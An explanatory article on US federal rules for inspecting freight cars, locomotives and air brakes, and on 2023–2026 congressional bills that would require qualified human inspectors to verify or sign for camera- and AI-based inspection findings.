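# Human Sign-off on Automated Inspection of Locomotives and Rail Cars

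## What is inspected on a freight train, and who may sign for it?

Federal rules require railroads in the United States to inspect a freight train's cars and test its air brakes before it leaves a yard, and to inspect locomotives on a separate schedule. People have traditionally done this work by walking the length of the train. Railroads have since added trackside sensors, called wayside detectors, that measure conditions such as bearing heat and wheel impact as equipment passes. They have also added inspection portals, trackside frames of cameras and lights that photograph a moving train so that software can search the images for defects.

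Human sign-off on automated inspection is the idea that a trained, named person should verify what the machines report, and that only such a person may sign the statement recording the inspection and its findings. Some members of the U.S. Congress have tried to make this law. The bill that applied the idea expressly to artificial intelligence lapsed, but related proposals were still pending in 2026, including the *Railway Safety Act of 2026*, which Senator Jon Husted introduced in February.

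The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) writes and enforces the current rail safety rules, which are in title 49 of the Code of Federal Regulations. Part 215 covers freight cars, part 229 covers locomotives, part 231 covers the ladders, handholds and hand brakes that workers use, and part 232 covers train brakes.

### The freight cars

Section 215.13, as printed in the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), requires a railroad to inspect each freight car before the train departs, at the place where the car joins the train. The inspection may come before or after a crew couples the car to the train.

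How thorough the pre-departure inspection must be depends on whether a designated inspector is on duty to do it. A designated inspector is someone the railroad has named, under section 215.11, as qualified to inspect freight cars. If one is on duty for that purpose, that inspector must inspect the car and determine whether it complies with all of part 215, which covers wheels, bearings, trucks (the wheeled frames under each end of a car), couplers and car bodies. If none is, the inspection must cover at least the shorter list in Appendix D. FindLaw's *§ 49.215.13 Pre-departure inspection*, a copy of the section from January 2025, gives both requirements.

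The shorter list covers "imminently hazardous conditions" likely to cause an accident before the train reaches its destination. It begins with a car body that leans to one side, sags, sits wrongly on its truck or has something dragging beneath it. CustomsMobile's *Appendix D to Part 215*, an early 2026 copy on a website that republishes federal rules, describes these as conditions a train crew member can readily discover "in the course of a customary inspection". So a conductor with no training as a car inspector may lawfully do the pre-departure inspection of all 100 cars if no designated inspector is on duty there to inspect cars.

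Unions call this a loophole. The Transportation Communications Union's *IAM Rail Division Applauds Bipartisan Senate Introduction of Railway Safety Act* (2026) argues that under the regulations, pre-departure inspections are meant to be done by carmen, the workers whose craft is inspecting and repairing rail cars, and that the bill would hold railroads to this. FRA wrote the exception into the rule on purpose, with its own appendix, so "loophole" is a slightly odd word for it. The complaint itself is harder to dismiss, because section 215.13 doesn't require a railroad to keep a designated inspector on duty at any particular yard. The railroad therefore determines, through its own staffing, which of the two inspections its cars get.

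Under the same section, however, performing the short inspection does not relieve the railroad of liability for any other breach of part 215. If the conductor checks everything in Appendix D and the train leaves with a defect that only the full list covers, the inspection was lawful, but the car may still be in violation. Under Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) enforcement guidance, a missing or improper pre-departure inspection is a violation separate from any defect on the car, and an FRA inspector may count a separate violation for each car.

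Part 231 covers safety appliances, which are the ladders, handholds, steps and hand brakes that keep a worker from falling while climbing on a car or riding on its side. It mostly specifies which fittings each type of car must have, where they go and how large they must be. An inspector walking the train to look for part 215 defects also looks for safety appliance defects, such as a bent ladder rung or a missing handhold, on the same pass.

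### The Class I brake test

A freight train's brakes work by air pressure. The locomotive pumps compressed air into a pipe that runs the length of the train, with hoses joining it between cars. When the pressure in the pipe drops, a piston on each car moves out of its cylinder and pushes the brake shoes against the wheels. Ordinary braking lowers the pressure by about 5 to 25 pounds per square inch (psi). If the train separates, the pipe opens, the pressure collapses and the brakes apply fully.

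The Class I brake test is the full inspection and test of this system, normally at the place where the railroad assembles the train. According to the Federal Railroad Administration's *Miscellaneous Amendments to Brake System Safety Standards and Codification of Waivers* (2020), a railroad must also do one after most changes to the make-up of the train, though adding or removing a single car or one solid block of cars does not trigger it. A third trigger is time "off air", meaning time without a continuous supply of compressed air of at least 60 psi. Until December 2020 a train could stand off air for four hours before it needed a new test. The 2020 rule made that 24 hours. (The definition of "previously tested equipment" in part 232 still had the old four-hour figure in the spring of 2025, in the copy of the rules kept by CustomsMobile.)

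The work starts with charging the brake pipe, from the locomotive or from a compressed-air supply in the yard. The next step is a check for leaks, since a pipe that loses too much air cannot signal reliably to the rear of a long train. One way to check is the air flow method, in which a calibrated gauge in the locomotive cab shows how many cubic feet of air per minute (CFM) the train needs to hold its pressure. The Code of Federal Regulations (2011) sets limits of 60 CFM of flow and a 15 psi difference in pressure along the train. If a train that qualified by this method exceeds either limit on the road and does not come back within it in a reasonable time, the crew must stop at the next available location and look for leaks. The 2020 rule also added to the regulations a waiver that had let trains with locomotives spread along their length run at a higher flow of 90 CFM.

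None of that requires anyone to stand beside a car, but the next stage does. The engineer lowers the pressure to apply the brakes, and the inspection covers the brake equipment on both sides of every car. According to the Federal Railroad Administration, the inspection must establish that the equipment is secure, that it does not bind or foul (have its movement restricted by friction, an obstruction or a snagged part), and that the brake applies and releases in response to the pressure signal.

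At the same stage the inspector checks piston travel, the distance the piston moves before the shoes press on the wheel. Too much travel means a weak brake. On cars with the common 12-inch-stroke cylinder, a brake whose piston travels more than 10½ inches does not count as effective. Other cars list their own limits on a decal or plate, including a range for the Class I test, and someone must adjust any piston travel outside that range. Finally, the engineer restores the pressure and the brakes must release, because a brake that stays on will drag and heat its wheel.

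Under the 2011 edition of the Code of Federal Regulations, every brake on a train must be effective before the train leaves a place where a Class I test is required. Some failures are allowed on the road, but a train may not move if fewer than 85 percent of its cars have working brakes.

That edition also shows how far FRA built the test around a person on the ground. The decal with the piston limits must be legible to "a person positioned safely beside the car". Equipment ordered since August 2002 must let an inspector see the brakes operate without getting on, under or between its parts. A gauge in the cab can show that air reaches the rear of the train and that the pipe is tight, but not that a car is missing a brake shoe or that a chain has snagged.

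Lighter tests exist for trains already on the road:

| Test | When the railroad must do it | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| Class IA | Every 1,000 miles | Everything in a Class I test, with looser limits on piston travel |
| Class II | On picking up cars that lack a compliant Class I record, where a full test is not possible | Leak check; charge to within 15 psi of working pressure; 20 psi reduction to apply the brakes; release; full Class I test at the next available location |
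| Class III | Whenever someone opens the brake pipe on an operating train | At least 60 psi at the rear; 20 psi reduction; check that the last car's brake applies and releases and that rear pressure returns |

The car with the most miles determines when the train reaches the 1,000-mile limit. If a train goes 500 miles and then picks up a block of cars that have run 800 miles since their last Class I test, the whole train needs a Class IA test within the next 200 miles, unless the crew gives those cars a new Class I test. The Class III test is the least demanding of the brake tests. It uses the last car to show that the pipe is open from end to end, and relies on earlier inspections for the condition of the other 99 brakes.

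### Designated inspectors and qualified mechanical inspectors

The two titles sound alike, and one carman may well hold both, but they come from different parts of the rules and have different requirements.

The designated inspector is a part 215 role that applies to freight cars generally. The inspector must have shown the railroad that they know part 215 and can inspect cars for compliance with it, and must be able to decide whether and how a defective car may move to a repair point. The railroad must keep a written record of each designation and the basis for it. Section 215.11 does not require a set number of training hours or that inspection be the person's main job. Designating nobody, or keeping no record of designations, is a violation with its own entry in the list of part 215 defect codes that CustomsMobile reproduced in August 2026.

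Part 232, which covers brakes, defines a qualified mechanical inspector (QMI) more strictly. A QMI's training must include "hands-on" experience, under supervision or in an apprenticeship, in troubleshooting, inspecting, testing, maintaining or repairing the brake components assigned to that person. A QMI must also have a current understanding of how to repair and maintain the safety-critical components. This kind of work must be the person's primary responsibility, which normally means at least half of working time, although FRA considers the overall circumstances when no single activity fills half the day. This last condition excludes most train crews, because even a conductor who tests brakes very well may spend most of the week running trains.

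Part 232 also has a lower grade, the "qualified person", who needs only the training for a particular task. The railroad decides who has that training. The definition gives the example of a person the railroad considers qualified for a Class II test, who "may or may not" be qualified for a Class I test. Class I tests are therefore not generally reserved for QMIs, and a properly trained conductor may perform one.

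Some trains do need the higher grade, including those with electronically controlled pneumatic brakes, where an electronic signal instead of a drop in air pressure triggers the brakes on each car. Section 232.607 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2014) requires such a train to have a Class I test by a QMI and a part 215 inspection by a designated inspector at its starting point. The short Appendix D inspection is not enough there, regardless of who is on duty.

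The railroad chooses who fills all these roles and judges whether each employee knows enough. FRA does not examine or license car inspectors, but it can check the railroad's training program and records and watch the work.

In 2025 and 2026, railroads and labor organizations disagreed over how much of brake inspectors' training must involve real equipment. Inspectors need periodic refresher courses with a hands-on portion. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Permitting Use of Computer-Based, Three-Dimensional Simulation for Periodic Refresher Training* (2026), a final rule published on August 31, lets railroads meet that portion with a computer simulation if a qualified instructor leads it. Initial training cannot be done by simulation alone. Four labor organizations generally opposed the change. The Brotherhood of Railway Carmen warned that using a keyboard and mouse is no substitute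 for handling the parts, and that experienced carmen would lose their skills. Railroads replied that a simulator can present faults and car types that a trainee might not see in a yard for years.

FRA relied on the record of BNSF Railway, which has had permission to train this way since 2012 and reports more than 72,000 training events covering over 25,000 employees. The agency found that brake-related accidents had fallen compared with the years before. This is somewhat reassuring, but a before-and-after comparison across a decade cannot separate the simulator's effect from that of other changes on the railroad. The rule also partly addresses the unions' worry about skill, because FRA expects a railroad to add other training, such as on actual equipment, for any employee who fails to show the necessary ability in the simulation.

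### Locomotives and the blue card

Locomotives have their own inspection rules. Part 229 has long required railroads to inspect each locomotive in use every calendar day, and more thoroughly at periodic intervals that FRA counts in 92-day quarters. An engineer taking charge of a locomotive must also know that its brakes work. The daily inspection does not have to be done by a QMI, but the Transportation Communications Union wants Congress to require one.

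Railroads record a locomotive's periodic inspection on Form FRA F 6180-49A, which railroaders call the blue card. The person who does the inspection signs the card, and a supervisor certifies that the work was done. The locomotive's hand or parking brake must also be inspected at least every 368 days, and the railroad may enter that date on the blue card or mark it on the locomotive itself.

In July 2025, the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA)'s *Amendments to Brake System Maintenance and Inspection Requirements* (2025) proposed changing some of these rules, mainly to lengthen maintenance intervals. Some electronic locomotive brakes could go 3,680 days, about ten years, between overhauls, up from 1,472 days under the older rule. Roughly 17,000 locomotives, over half the US operating fleet, have electronic brakes of the kinds FRA had studied. The proposal also called for dropping a duplicate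 requirement to note the air-flow gauge's calibration date on the blue card, and for letting workers sign the required records electronically with a "unique employee identifier."

The final rule took effect on September 30, 2026, according to the American Public Transportation Association's notice, *Amendments to Brake System Maintenance and Inspection Retirements* (2026). The U.S. Department of Transportation's official summary, *Amendments to Brake System Maintenance and Inspection Requirements*, describes the rule as incorporating longstanding waivers on locomotive brake maintenance and inspection. The proposed electronic signature would still tie the record to one identifiable employee.

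The blue card is unusually specific. A Class I brake test also leaves a record, and cars that arrive without a compliant one need further testing. Section 215.13 requires no signed record of the part 215 inspection, the most basic inspection on the train, so it does not say who may sign. The railroad must be able to show in writing whom it designated as an inspector and why, but the section does not require that inspector, or a conductor working from Appendix D, to sign a statement that the 100 cars passed.

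Where part 232 does require a record, its accuracy has legal weight, and anyone who knowingly and willfully falsifies one faces criminal penalties.

### Waivers

A railroad that wants to do something the rules do not allow can ask FRA for a waiver, which usually comes with conditions and an end date. A federal statute lets the government waive a rail safety rule if the waiver is "in the public interest and consistent with railroad safety", and section 232.7 repeats this test for brakes. The petition goes to FRA's Railroad Safety Board, which typically decides after publishing a notice and taking public comments. The railroad must keep complying with the rule while the board considers the petition.

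Neither half of the waiver test contains a number, and the test does not explicitly require the railroad to prove that its alternative catches as many defects as the existing inspection. Part 232 has a separate "special approval" procedure for requests such as an alternative way of testing a single car's brakes. In the 2011 edition, that procedure requires the petitioner to supply data or analysis for FRA to judge whether the substitute gives "at least an equivalent level of safety" or otherwise meets the rules. The waiver test gives the board more discretion, both to grant a request and to deny one.

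The board does turn petitions down. In December 2017 the Association of American Railroads, the trade group of the large freight railroads, asked for a waiver to let trains stand off air for longer than four hours without a new Class I test. The board refused because the petition lacked enough supporting data and because such a broad change belonged in a rulemaking. The association then petitioned for a new rule in 2018, which led to the 24-hour limit of 2020.

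Many waivers are far more modest. In June 2026 the Federal Railroad Administration (2026) published a petition from the Terminal Railroad Association of St. Louis to renew relief under a docket from 2013. It concerns one train of empty cars that runs as a transfer train, meaning it travels no more than 20 miles. Instead of the brake test that the rules prescribe for transfer trains, the railroad would do a Class III test and a roll-by inspection, in which someone watches the equipment as it moves past.

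A waiver can also test a practice before it becomes a permanent rule. FRA let railroads with digital, self-diagnosing air-flow gauges go 184 days between calibrations. Under that waiver, 98 percent of the devices stayed in calibration on each day of the interval without attention, compared with 78 percent before it. FRA cited this result in 2025 when it proposed adding the practice to the brake rules. A railroad that wanted FRA to accept a new inspection machine would have an obvious reason to seek a waiver first.

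### Whether a camera or sensor can do the inspection

Under the current text, no camera or sensor can satisfy any of these inspections by itself without a waiver. Where a designated inspector is on duty, section 215.13 requires "that inspector" to make the freight car inspection. Part 232 defines both the qualified person and the QMI by their instruction and training. A machine may supply a reading within a test, as the air-flow gauge does, but a person performs the test. Under waivers, some railroads use wheel-temperature readings in place of part of the hands-on brake inspection.

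The wording is looser in two places. For yards without a designated inspector, section 215.13 specifies what the inspection must cover but not who must make it. A railroad could argue that a portal able to detect every condition in Appendix D meets the requirement, but this argument looks weak because the appendix describes those conditions as ones that a crew member would find in a customary inspection. The section also doesn't specify where a designated inspector must stand, so an inspector who studied portal images of all 100 cars at a desk might have made the inspection, at least for defects that the images show. That reading is much harder to apply to the brake test, because someone has to adjust a piston that is out of range.

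A railroad may still use cameras in addition to its inspectors. Part 232 expressly allows railroads to adopt extra or stricter requirements, as long as they are consistent with the rules.

FRA amended its equipment rules repeatedly in 2026 without changing who may inspect the equipment. Besides the changes to brake maintenance and refresher training, one final rule lets railroads run freight cars more than 50 years old after giving notice instead of getting special approval, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation. APTA's *Regulatory Relief for End of Car Cushioning Units* (2026) describes another, which makes permanent a waiver on the devices that absorb shocks between cars. FRA's *Expanding Certain Locomotive Wheel Set Diameter Variations* allows larger differences in wheel size on some locomotives. These three rules concern the condition of the equipment and the paperwork for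 keeping it in service.

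## What would the proposed laws require, and how far have they got?

None of the rules that FRA amended in 2026 settles who should check a machine's findings. Members of Congress have proposed bills that would settle this, or at least change who inspects the equipment and how much time inspectors get. None had become law by early December 2026. The Railway Safety Act of 2026 had advanced furthest, clearing a House committee as part of a much larger transportation bill. Its inspection provisions do not mention artificial intelligence, and the bill that did was older and had already lapsed.

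### The clause on artificial intelligence

Representatives Melanie Stansbury of New Mexico and Jamaal Bowman of New York introduced the Rail Worker and Community Safety Act, a broad labor bill, during the 118th Congress (January 2023 to January 2025). The Brotherhood of Locomotive Engineers and Trainmen (BLET), one of more than a dozen labor organizations that backed the bill, highlighted its provisions on two-person crews, close-call reporting, wayside detectors and paid sick leave. The BLET did not highlight equipment inspection, which the bill covers in the three clauses of section 13.

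AGORA's *Rail Worker and Community Safety Act, Sec. 13 (Equipment Inspections)*, a copy of the section in an online collection of AI laws and policies, lists the bill as defunct. (A bill that Congress has not passed lapses when the two-year Congress ends.) Had it passed, the Secretary of Transportation would have had 12 months to issue regulations that would:

1. prohibit any train from leaving a switchyard before workers have completed all required brake inspections of its locomotives and cars;
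2. allow only the QMI assigned to inspect a locomotive or car to sign the blue card, the record of a satisfactory Class I brake test, or the form for the end-of-train device (a unit on the last car that reports brake pressure to the cab);
3. require a QMI to verify or validate any part 215 inspection that uses inspection technologies, "including artificial intelligence or camera-based systems".

The switchyard rule would have added little to existing law. A railroad already has to complete the Class I brake test before a newly assembled train leaves, and the word "required" would have preserved the exceptions. A train that picks up untested cars where a full test is not possible could still have continued after a Class II test, and a railroad with a waiver could still have followed it.

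The signature rule would have changed much more. Part 232 lets a properly trained conductor perform a Class I brake test, and section 13 would have stopped that conductor from signing for it. In practice, a railroad would have needed a QMI wherever it does Class I tests, including small yards where the train crew now does the work. The rule depends on who was assigned to inspect the equipment, so it might not have stopped an assigned QMI from signing for a test somebody else performed. It is also unclear whether supervisors could have gone on certifying the work on the blue card, as they do now.

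The rule on AI and cameras covers only part 215. It omits the brake test in part 232, the locomotive inspections in part 229 and the ladders and handholds in part 231, although railroads could use cameras to inspect any of this equipment. The signature rule would have filled part of this gap by requiring a QMI to sign the brake record however the railroad had gathered its evidence, but the QMI could have signed without looking at any pictures.

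A more serious problem is that section 13 would not have required anyone to sign a record of the freight car inspection, and section 215.13 does not require one either. A QMI would have had to verify what the software found on each car, but an FRA inspector checking months later whether the QMI had done so would have had no form to consult, unless FRA had added one in its regulations.

The job title doesn't fit the task well either. Part 215 relies on designated inspectors, while the QMI title comes from the brake rules in part 232, and section 13 does not redefine it for freight cars. Read literally, section 13 would have let a QMI whose training and daily work concern brake valves verify a software finding about a cracked wheel, but not a designated inspector with 20 years of experience inspecting wheels who did not meet the part 232 definition. Many carmen meet both standards, so the mismatch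 might have mattered less in a large yard than the wording suggests.

Section 13 also leaves "verification or validation" undefined, and either one would satisfy it. A QMI's task could range from walking the whole train again to confirming a handful of alerts at a desk, without ever looking at the cars on which the software found nothing. AGORA's own summary changes the meaning by saying that a QMI must verify the inspection *technologies*, which could mean approving a system once. But the bill's text applies the duty to "any inspection", which suggests a check every time.

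The clause would also have penalized railroads for giving extra help to their least specialized inspectors, which the sponsors presumably did not intend. In a yard with no designated inspector on duty, a conductor may lawfully check the cars against Appendix D alone. If the railroad gave that conductor pictures from an inspection portal, the inspection would use a camera-based system and a QMI would have to verify it. Without the pictures, no QMI would be necessary.

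FRA could have fixed most of these faults, because the bill ordered it to write regulations and the agency routinely adds definitions and forms. But twelve months is a short time for that work. FRA's locomotive brake amendments, which mostly turned existing waivers into rules, took effect 14 months after the agency proposed them in July 2025.

### Other bills on inspectors and their time

Senator John Fetterman of Pennsylvania took a simpler approach to signatures in the Railway Accountability Act of 2023. The bill would require the mechanic who "actually inspects" a locomotive or car to attest to its safety, according to his office's summary, *Railway Accountability Act*. This would close the gap in section 13 by tying the statement to the person who did the work rather than the person assigned to it. The bill does not reserve the statement for a QMI.

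The same section of Fetterman's bill would have prohibited mechanics from inspecting a locomotive or car while the train is moving, which would have ruled out roll-by inspections by mechanics. The effect on inspection portals is harder to predict. Portals photograph moving trains, but a mechanic might not study the pictures until an hour later, when the train is standing in a yard. The bill would also have put information about FRA's safety waivers in one public place, because Fetterman's office considered it too hard to find.

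Representative Chris Deluzio introduced the *Railway Safety Act of 2025* as H.R. 928 in February 2025. His Pennsylvania district borders East Palestine, Ohio, where a Norfolk Southern train carrying hazardous materials derailed in 2023. The bill would require the Secretary to review the inspection rules and update them "as necessary" to create a minimum time that a QMI must spend on each car or locomotive. It does not set the number of minutes. It would also require a QMI to inspect all equipment in trains that carry hazardous materials, at intervals the Secretary chooses.

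For those trains, H.R. 928 would require the Secretary to "immediately amend" the paragraph of section 215.13 that permits the short Appendix D inspection, but it does not say what the amendment must be. The sponsors presumably wanted a full inspection of these cars, but adding one item to the Appendix D list would satisfy the bill as written.

H.R. 928 also addresses automation, in a list of things its inspection section does not do. The section would not limit pilot programs for automated train inspection or direct the Secretary to waive any existing inspection requirement for them. Railroads could therefore keep testing their machines, and FRA would still decide whether a test could replace any human work. This provision is much more neutral than section 13. It would not require a QMI to verify a machine's findings or give the machine any new legal standing.

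The *Reducing Accidents In Locomotives Act* (2025), a rival draft from the same month by Representative Emilia Sykes of Ohio, omits the minimum inspection time and instead prohibits railroads from limiting how long an inspection takes. Its inspection section now appears almost word for word in the Railway Safety Act of 2026, with an addition on periodic car inspections.

Replacing the minimum time with a ban on time limits could let automation shorten inspections, because the inspector would decide when a car is finished. A minimum applies to the inspector as well as the railroad, so a QMI with excellent pictures of a car would still have to spend the full time on it.

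| Bill | Who must inspect or sign | Time for the inspection | Automated inspection | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Railway Accountability Act (2023) | The mechanic who inspected attests to the equipment's safety | No rule in the sponsor's summary | Mechanics may not inspect moving equipment | Lapsed |
| Rail Worker and Community Safety Act (118th Congress) | Only the assigned QMI signs brake and blue card records | No rule in section 13 | A QMI verifies or validates part 215 inspections that use it | Lapsed |
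| Railway Safety Act of 2025 (H.R. 928) | A QMI inspects equipment in trains with hazardous materials | Minimum time per car or locomotive | Pilot programs may continue | In committee |
| Railway Safety Act of 2026 (S. 3903) | Designated inspectors for cars; an additional QMI inspection for locomotives | Railroads may not limit it | Performance standards for defect detectors | Senate bill in committee; House committee added a version to H.R. 8870 |

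### What the Railway Safety Act of 2026 would change

Senator Husted's bill, S. 3903, has the long title *To enhance safety requirements for trains transporting hazardous materials* (2026). Its House companion, H.R. 7748, followed on March 2, according to a U.S. Congress bill record. Section 105 contains the inspection provisions.

The ban on time limits would apply without FRA having to write a regulation. No railroad could limit the time an employee needs to complete a car, locomotive or brake inspection, but employees would have to work promptly and could delay only for safety reasons. The section does not regulate staffing, so a railroad could still assign two inspectors to a yard that needs six, and trains would be delayed while those two took the time they needed.

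Within 120 days of enactment, the Secretary would also have to amend the pre-departure rules for Class I railroads, the largest freight carriers. Each railroad would have to identify inspection locations after consulting FRA, consult it again every year, and have designated inspectors available at those locations. A designated inspector would have to inspect every freight car at one of these locations "in the direction of travel as soon as practicable".

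That last phrase suggests that the conductor's Appendix D inspection would survive, because the clause wouldn't need to specify the direction of travel if every car had a full inspection before leaving. A car could apparently leave a small yard on a conductor's check and get its full inspection later on its route. The railroad would choose the inspection locations. It would have to consult FRA, but the clause gives the agency no explicit power to reject the list. This is a real improvement on the present rule, but it falls short of requiring a carman to inspect every car before departure.

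The wording also weakens the argument that section 215.13 lets a designated inspector work from a distant desk. S. 3903 would require the railroad to have inspectors available *at* the inspection location. They could still use portal images, but an office several states away would be hard to describe as the car's location.

This bill would require periodic inspections of freight cars for the first time, in addition to the check before departure. The Secretary would have a year to write the rules. For Class I railroads, only designated inspectors whose primary responsibility is inspecting, testing, maintaining or repairing freight cars could do these inspections, a condition that resembles the QMI's. The deadline for the first round could be no earlier than six years after the regulations, and the rules could require later inspections at most once every five years. If Congress passed the bill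 in early 2027 and the Secretary took the full year, the first periodic inspections would not be due before 2034.

For locomotives in service on Class I railroads, the Secretary would review the rules and amend them "as necessary" to require "an additional daily inspection" by a QMI between the existing periodic intervals. This could mean that a QMI inspects each locomotive every day, but it more likely means one extra inspection of the daily type during each interval, because there would be no need to mention the intervals if inspections were required every day.

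Finally, FRA's parent department would audit every Class I railroad at least once every five years. Auditors would have to determine, among other things, whether managers "coerce employees to sign off" on inspection or repair records. They would also make sure that the railroad's procedures assign each inspection only to people the rules allow to do it. A railroad could dispute that a deficiency exists before having to eliminate it. These audits could make signatures more trustworthy, but the section does not make coercion a separate offense, and auditors who may come only once every five years would depend heavily on employees being willing to talk. The department would have to consult the unions in each audit, which should help.

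Section 105 does not restrict who may sign an inspection record, and it does not require anyone to verify a machine's findings. The bill deals with machines separately in section 107, which defines a defect detector broadly as any equipment "situated within the rail system" that can detect and communicate a potential safety condition. This definition includes inspection portals as well as bearing-heat sensors.

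Under section 107, FRA would evaluate detector systems, including their alert thresholds and "trending algorithms", and issue a final rule within two years of enactment. Class I railroads would then have a year to submit plans for their detector networks, and three years from the rule to implement them. The rule would set performance standards based on how well a system identifies defects before they are likely to cause an accident. Railroads would have to report data on the detectors' effectiveness, including failures, and train the people who receive and review alerts. The bill does not require those reviewers to be QMIs or designated inspectors.

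The bill would require each railroad to keep records on its detector network for at least five years, but it excludes data on individual alerts, which would make human review difficult to check. If a reviewer dismissed an alert about a car that derailed eight months later, the five-year rule would not guarantee that a record of the decision still existed, though other rules or the railroad's own policy might preserve it.

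The Railway Safety Act of 2026 gives inspectors more time and sets standards for machines, but it does not connect the two as section 13 was meant to. A railroad could comply with both sections without its inspectors ever seeing its cameras' output.

### The BUILD America 250 Act

Standalone rail safety bills have repeatedly stalled. Office of Congressman Deluzio's *Deluzio Statement on Advancing His 'Railway Safety Act' Through Must-Pass Transportation Bill* dates the original Railway Safety Act to March 2023, the month after the derailment. In May 2026 supporters attached the latest version to H.R. 8870, the BUILD America 250 Act, which would fund highways, transit and rail for five years. Congress renews these programs regularly and can't easily let them expire, so a provision has better prospects inside such a bill than alone.

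The draft that leaders of the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee released on May 17 left out the Railway Safety Act, and President Trump publicly endorsed the act that week, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump-Backed Rail Safety Bid Cleared by GOP-Led House Panel* (2026). On May 21 the committee voted 54 to 11 to adopt the act as an amendment by Troy Nehls, a Texas Republican who had worked with Deluzio. Roll Call's *Surface transportation bill approved by House committee* (2026) reported that ten Republicans, including the committee's chairman, Sam Graves of Missouri, and one independent voted no.

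Bloomberg Law identified the measure as H.R. 928, the 2025 bill with the minimum inspection times. The amendment text posted by the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee (2026) refers instead to the Railway Safety Act of 2026, as does Deluzio's office. The committee's vote may therefore not bring in a minimum time per car.

How much of the inspection section would bind the government is open to some dispute. Under the wording of S. 3903, the Secretary "shall amend" the pre-departure rules for freight cars but amends the locomotive rules only "as necessary". The ban on time limits requires no decision by the Secretary. Eno Center for Transportation's *Detail on T&I Adopted Amendments* lists inspection requirements among the updates that the amendment leaves to the Secretary's discretion, which on that wording is right about locomotives but wrong about freight cars.

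After a 14-hour session, the committee approved the whole of H.R. 8870 by 62 votes to 2, with three members not voting. Graves voted for the final bill even though it contained an amendment he had opposed (House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee, 2026). The two opponents were Jerrold Nadler, a New York Democrat, and Scott Perry, a Pennsylvania Republican. This vote is weak evidence of support for the inspection provisions, because most of those members were voting for five years of transportation money, so the 54 to 11 vote is the better measure.

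### Performance-based rules and the bar on waivers

Two other parts of H.R. 8870 would affect automated inspection, and they pull in opposite directions.

Section 10404 concerns performance-based rules, which set a result and leave the method to the railroad. For example, instead of requiring a person to inspect both sides of a train, a rule could require a railroad to find a given share of its defective brakes and let it use people, cameras or both. According to the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee's own summary, *ANS to H.R. 8870, BUILD America 250 Act*, the Secretary would have to consider whether a performance-based approach is appropriate when making rules, and explain any decision not to use one.

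The machinists' union, whose members include many rail mechanics, wants Congress to strike or rewrite section 10404. IAM Union's *BUILD America 250 Act* warns that railroads could satisfy safety rules with "outcome metrics they help define". The section could lead to that, but a duty to consider performance-based rules does not itself replace any existing rule. The union does have a point that the section would push officials toward performance targets. They would have to justify keeping a prescribed human inspection in a new rule, but would not have the same duty when replacing one with a target.

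An amendment by Dina Titus, a Nevada Democrat, pushes in the opposite direction. Most of it concerns railroad track, including a minimum frequency for visual inspections, which is why the track workers' union celebrated it. BMWED (2026) credits Jeff Van Drew, a New Jersey Republican, as co-leader. The committee adopted it 35 to 31. According to Roll Call, its supporters were five Republicans and every Democrat except Rick Larsen of Washington, the committee's senior Democrat, who voted no to honor an agreement between the party leaders.

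One subsection of the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee's *Amendment Offered by Ms. Titus of Nevada* (2026) would bar the Secretary from granting a waiver, exemption or modification of *any* FRA safety regulation if the proposed alternative method of inspection, detection or monitoring "fails to identify or detect all defect conditions" that the applicable rules recognize as unsafe. The section's heading refers only to track, and a railroad might argue that this narrows the subsection. But the text covers every safety regulation in FRA's chapter of the Code, including the rules on freight cars, locomotives and brakes.

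This is far stricter than the present waiver test, and the Titus amendment would expressly override the statute that contains that test. It would also be stricter than the equivalence standard for special approvals under the brake rules, because an alternative could be safer overall and still fail. Suppose a rule lists 20 defects and a portal can detect only 18 of them, but detects those so reliably that it catches more defects in total than a person on foot does. A performance-based rule that counted total defects found could accept the portal. The Titus amendment would rule out a waiver for it because it cannot detect the other two, even though the person on foot also misses some defects.

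The bar could also apply to waivers that don't involve new technology. The relief for the St. Louis transfer train is one example, because a Class III test and a roll-by inspection seem unlikely to detect every recognized brake defect. Any renewal of the waivers for wheel-temperature readings would raise the same question.

The amendment's effect depends largely on how FRA and the courts would interpret "fails to identify or detect". The phrase could mean that a method has no way of detecting some type of defect, such as one on a surface the camera never photographs, or that it sometimes misses a defect it is designed to find. No inspection method, human or mechanical, would pass the second test. The first, narrower meaning seems more sensible. Under it, a railroad might still qualify by proposing a combined method in which a portal looks for 18 conditions and a person checks the other two.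 The amendment would then mainly require people to check whatever the machine can't, rather than ban automation.

Congress could enact section 10404 and the waiver bar together without a formal contradiction, because one governs how FRA writes rules and the other governs exceptions to them. The result would be strange, however. FRA could adopt a permanent, nationwide rule that accepted a portal with known blind spots, but it could not let one railroad try the same portal for two years under a waiver. It usually makes more sense to do the trial first, as FRA did with the digital air-flow gauges. (A very broad reading of "modification" could prevent the permanent rule as well, though "grant" suggests that Titus had individual requests in mind.)

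Railroads could still collect evidence in one way, by running a portal alongside their inspectors and comparing the results. This requires no waiver because the inspectors keep doing the full inspection. The comparison would show which defects the portal and the inspectors each find, but not how safety, or the inspectors' skill and attention, would change once a railroad relied on the portal.

### Where the bills stood in December 2026

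The committee vote in May was the last major step. According to *Bury the BUILD Act and start over in 2027* (Davis, 2026), the full House had not debated or voted on H.R. 8870 by early November and was unlikely to do so before the new Congress. Husted's bill remained a separate measure in the Senate, which had referred it to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. As of early August, the Senate had not released its own comprehensive transportation bill, according to Roads & Bridges' *Senate Proposes IIJA Extension as Congress Buys More Time*.

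Congress instead extended the Infrastructure Investment and Jobs Act of 2021, which authorizes the existing transportation programs and was due to expire on September 30, 2026. The Senate passed a stopgap by 90 votes to 6 on August 8, according to Roads & Bridges' *Senate Passes Stopgap Transportation Extension, Pushing IIJA Deadline to December*. By late September the new deadline was December 11, though Obando (2026), in *Infrastructure contractors dodged a funding cliff, but another looms on Dec. 11*, quoted an attorney's warning that "not all of the money moved with it". The extension keeps the programs running but does not enact any of the inspection provisions in H.R. 8870.

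With that deadline days away, lawmakers expected another temporary measure. Trapnell (2026), in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*, reported that the administration had suggested extending government funding through March 31, while some Democrats preferred February. Either extension would run into the next Congress, which begins in January 2027. H.R. 8870, S. 3903, H.R. 7748 and H.R. 928 will lapse when that Congress begins unless they are passed first, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

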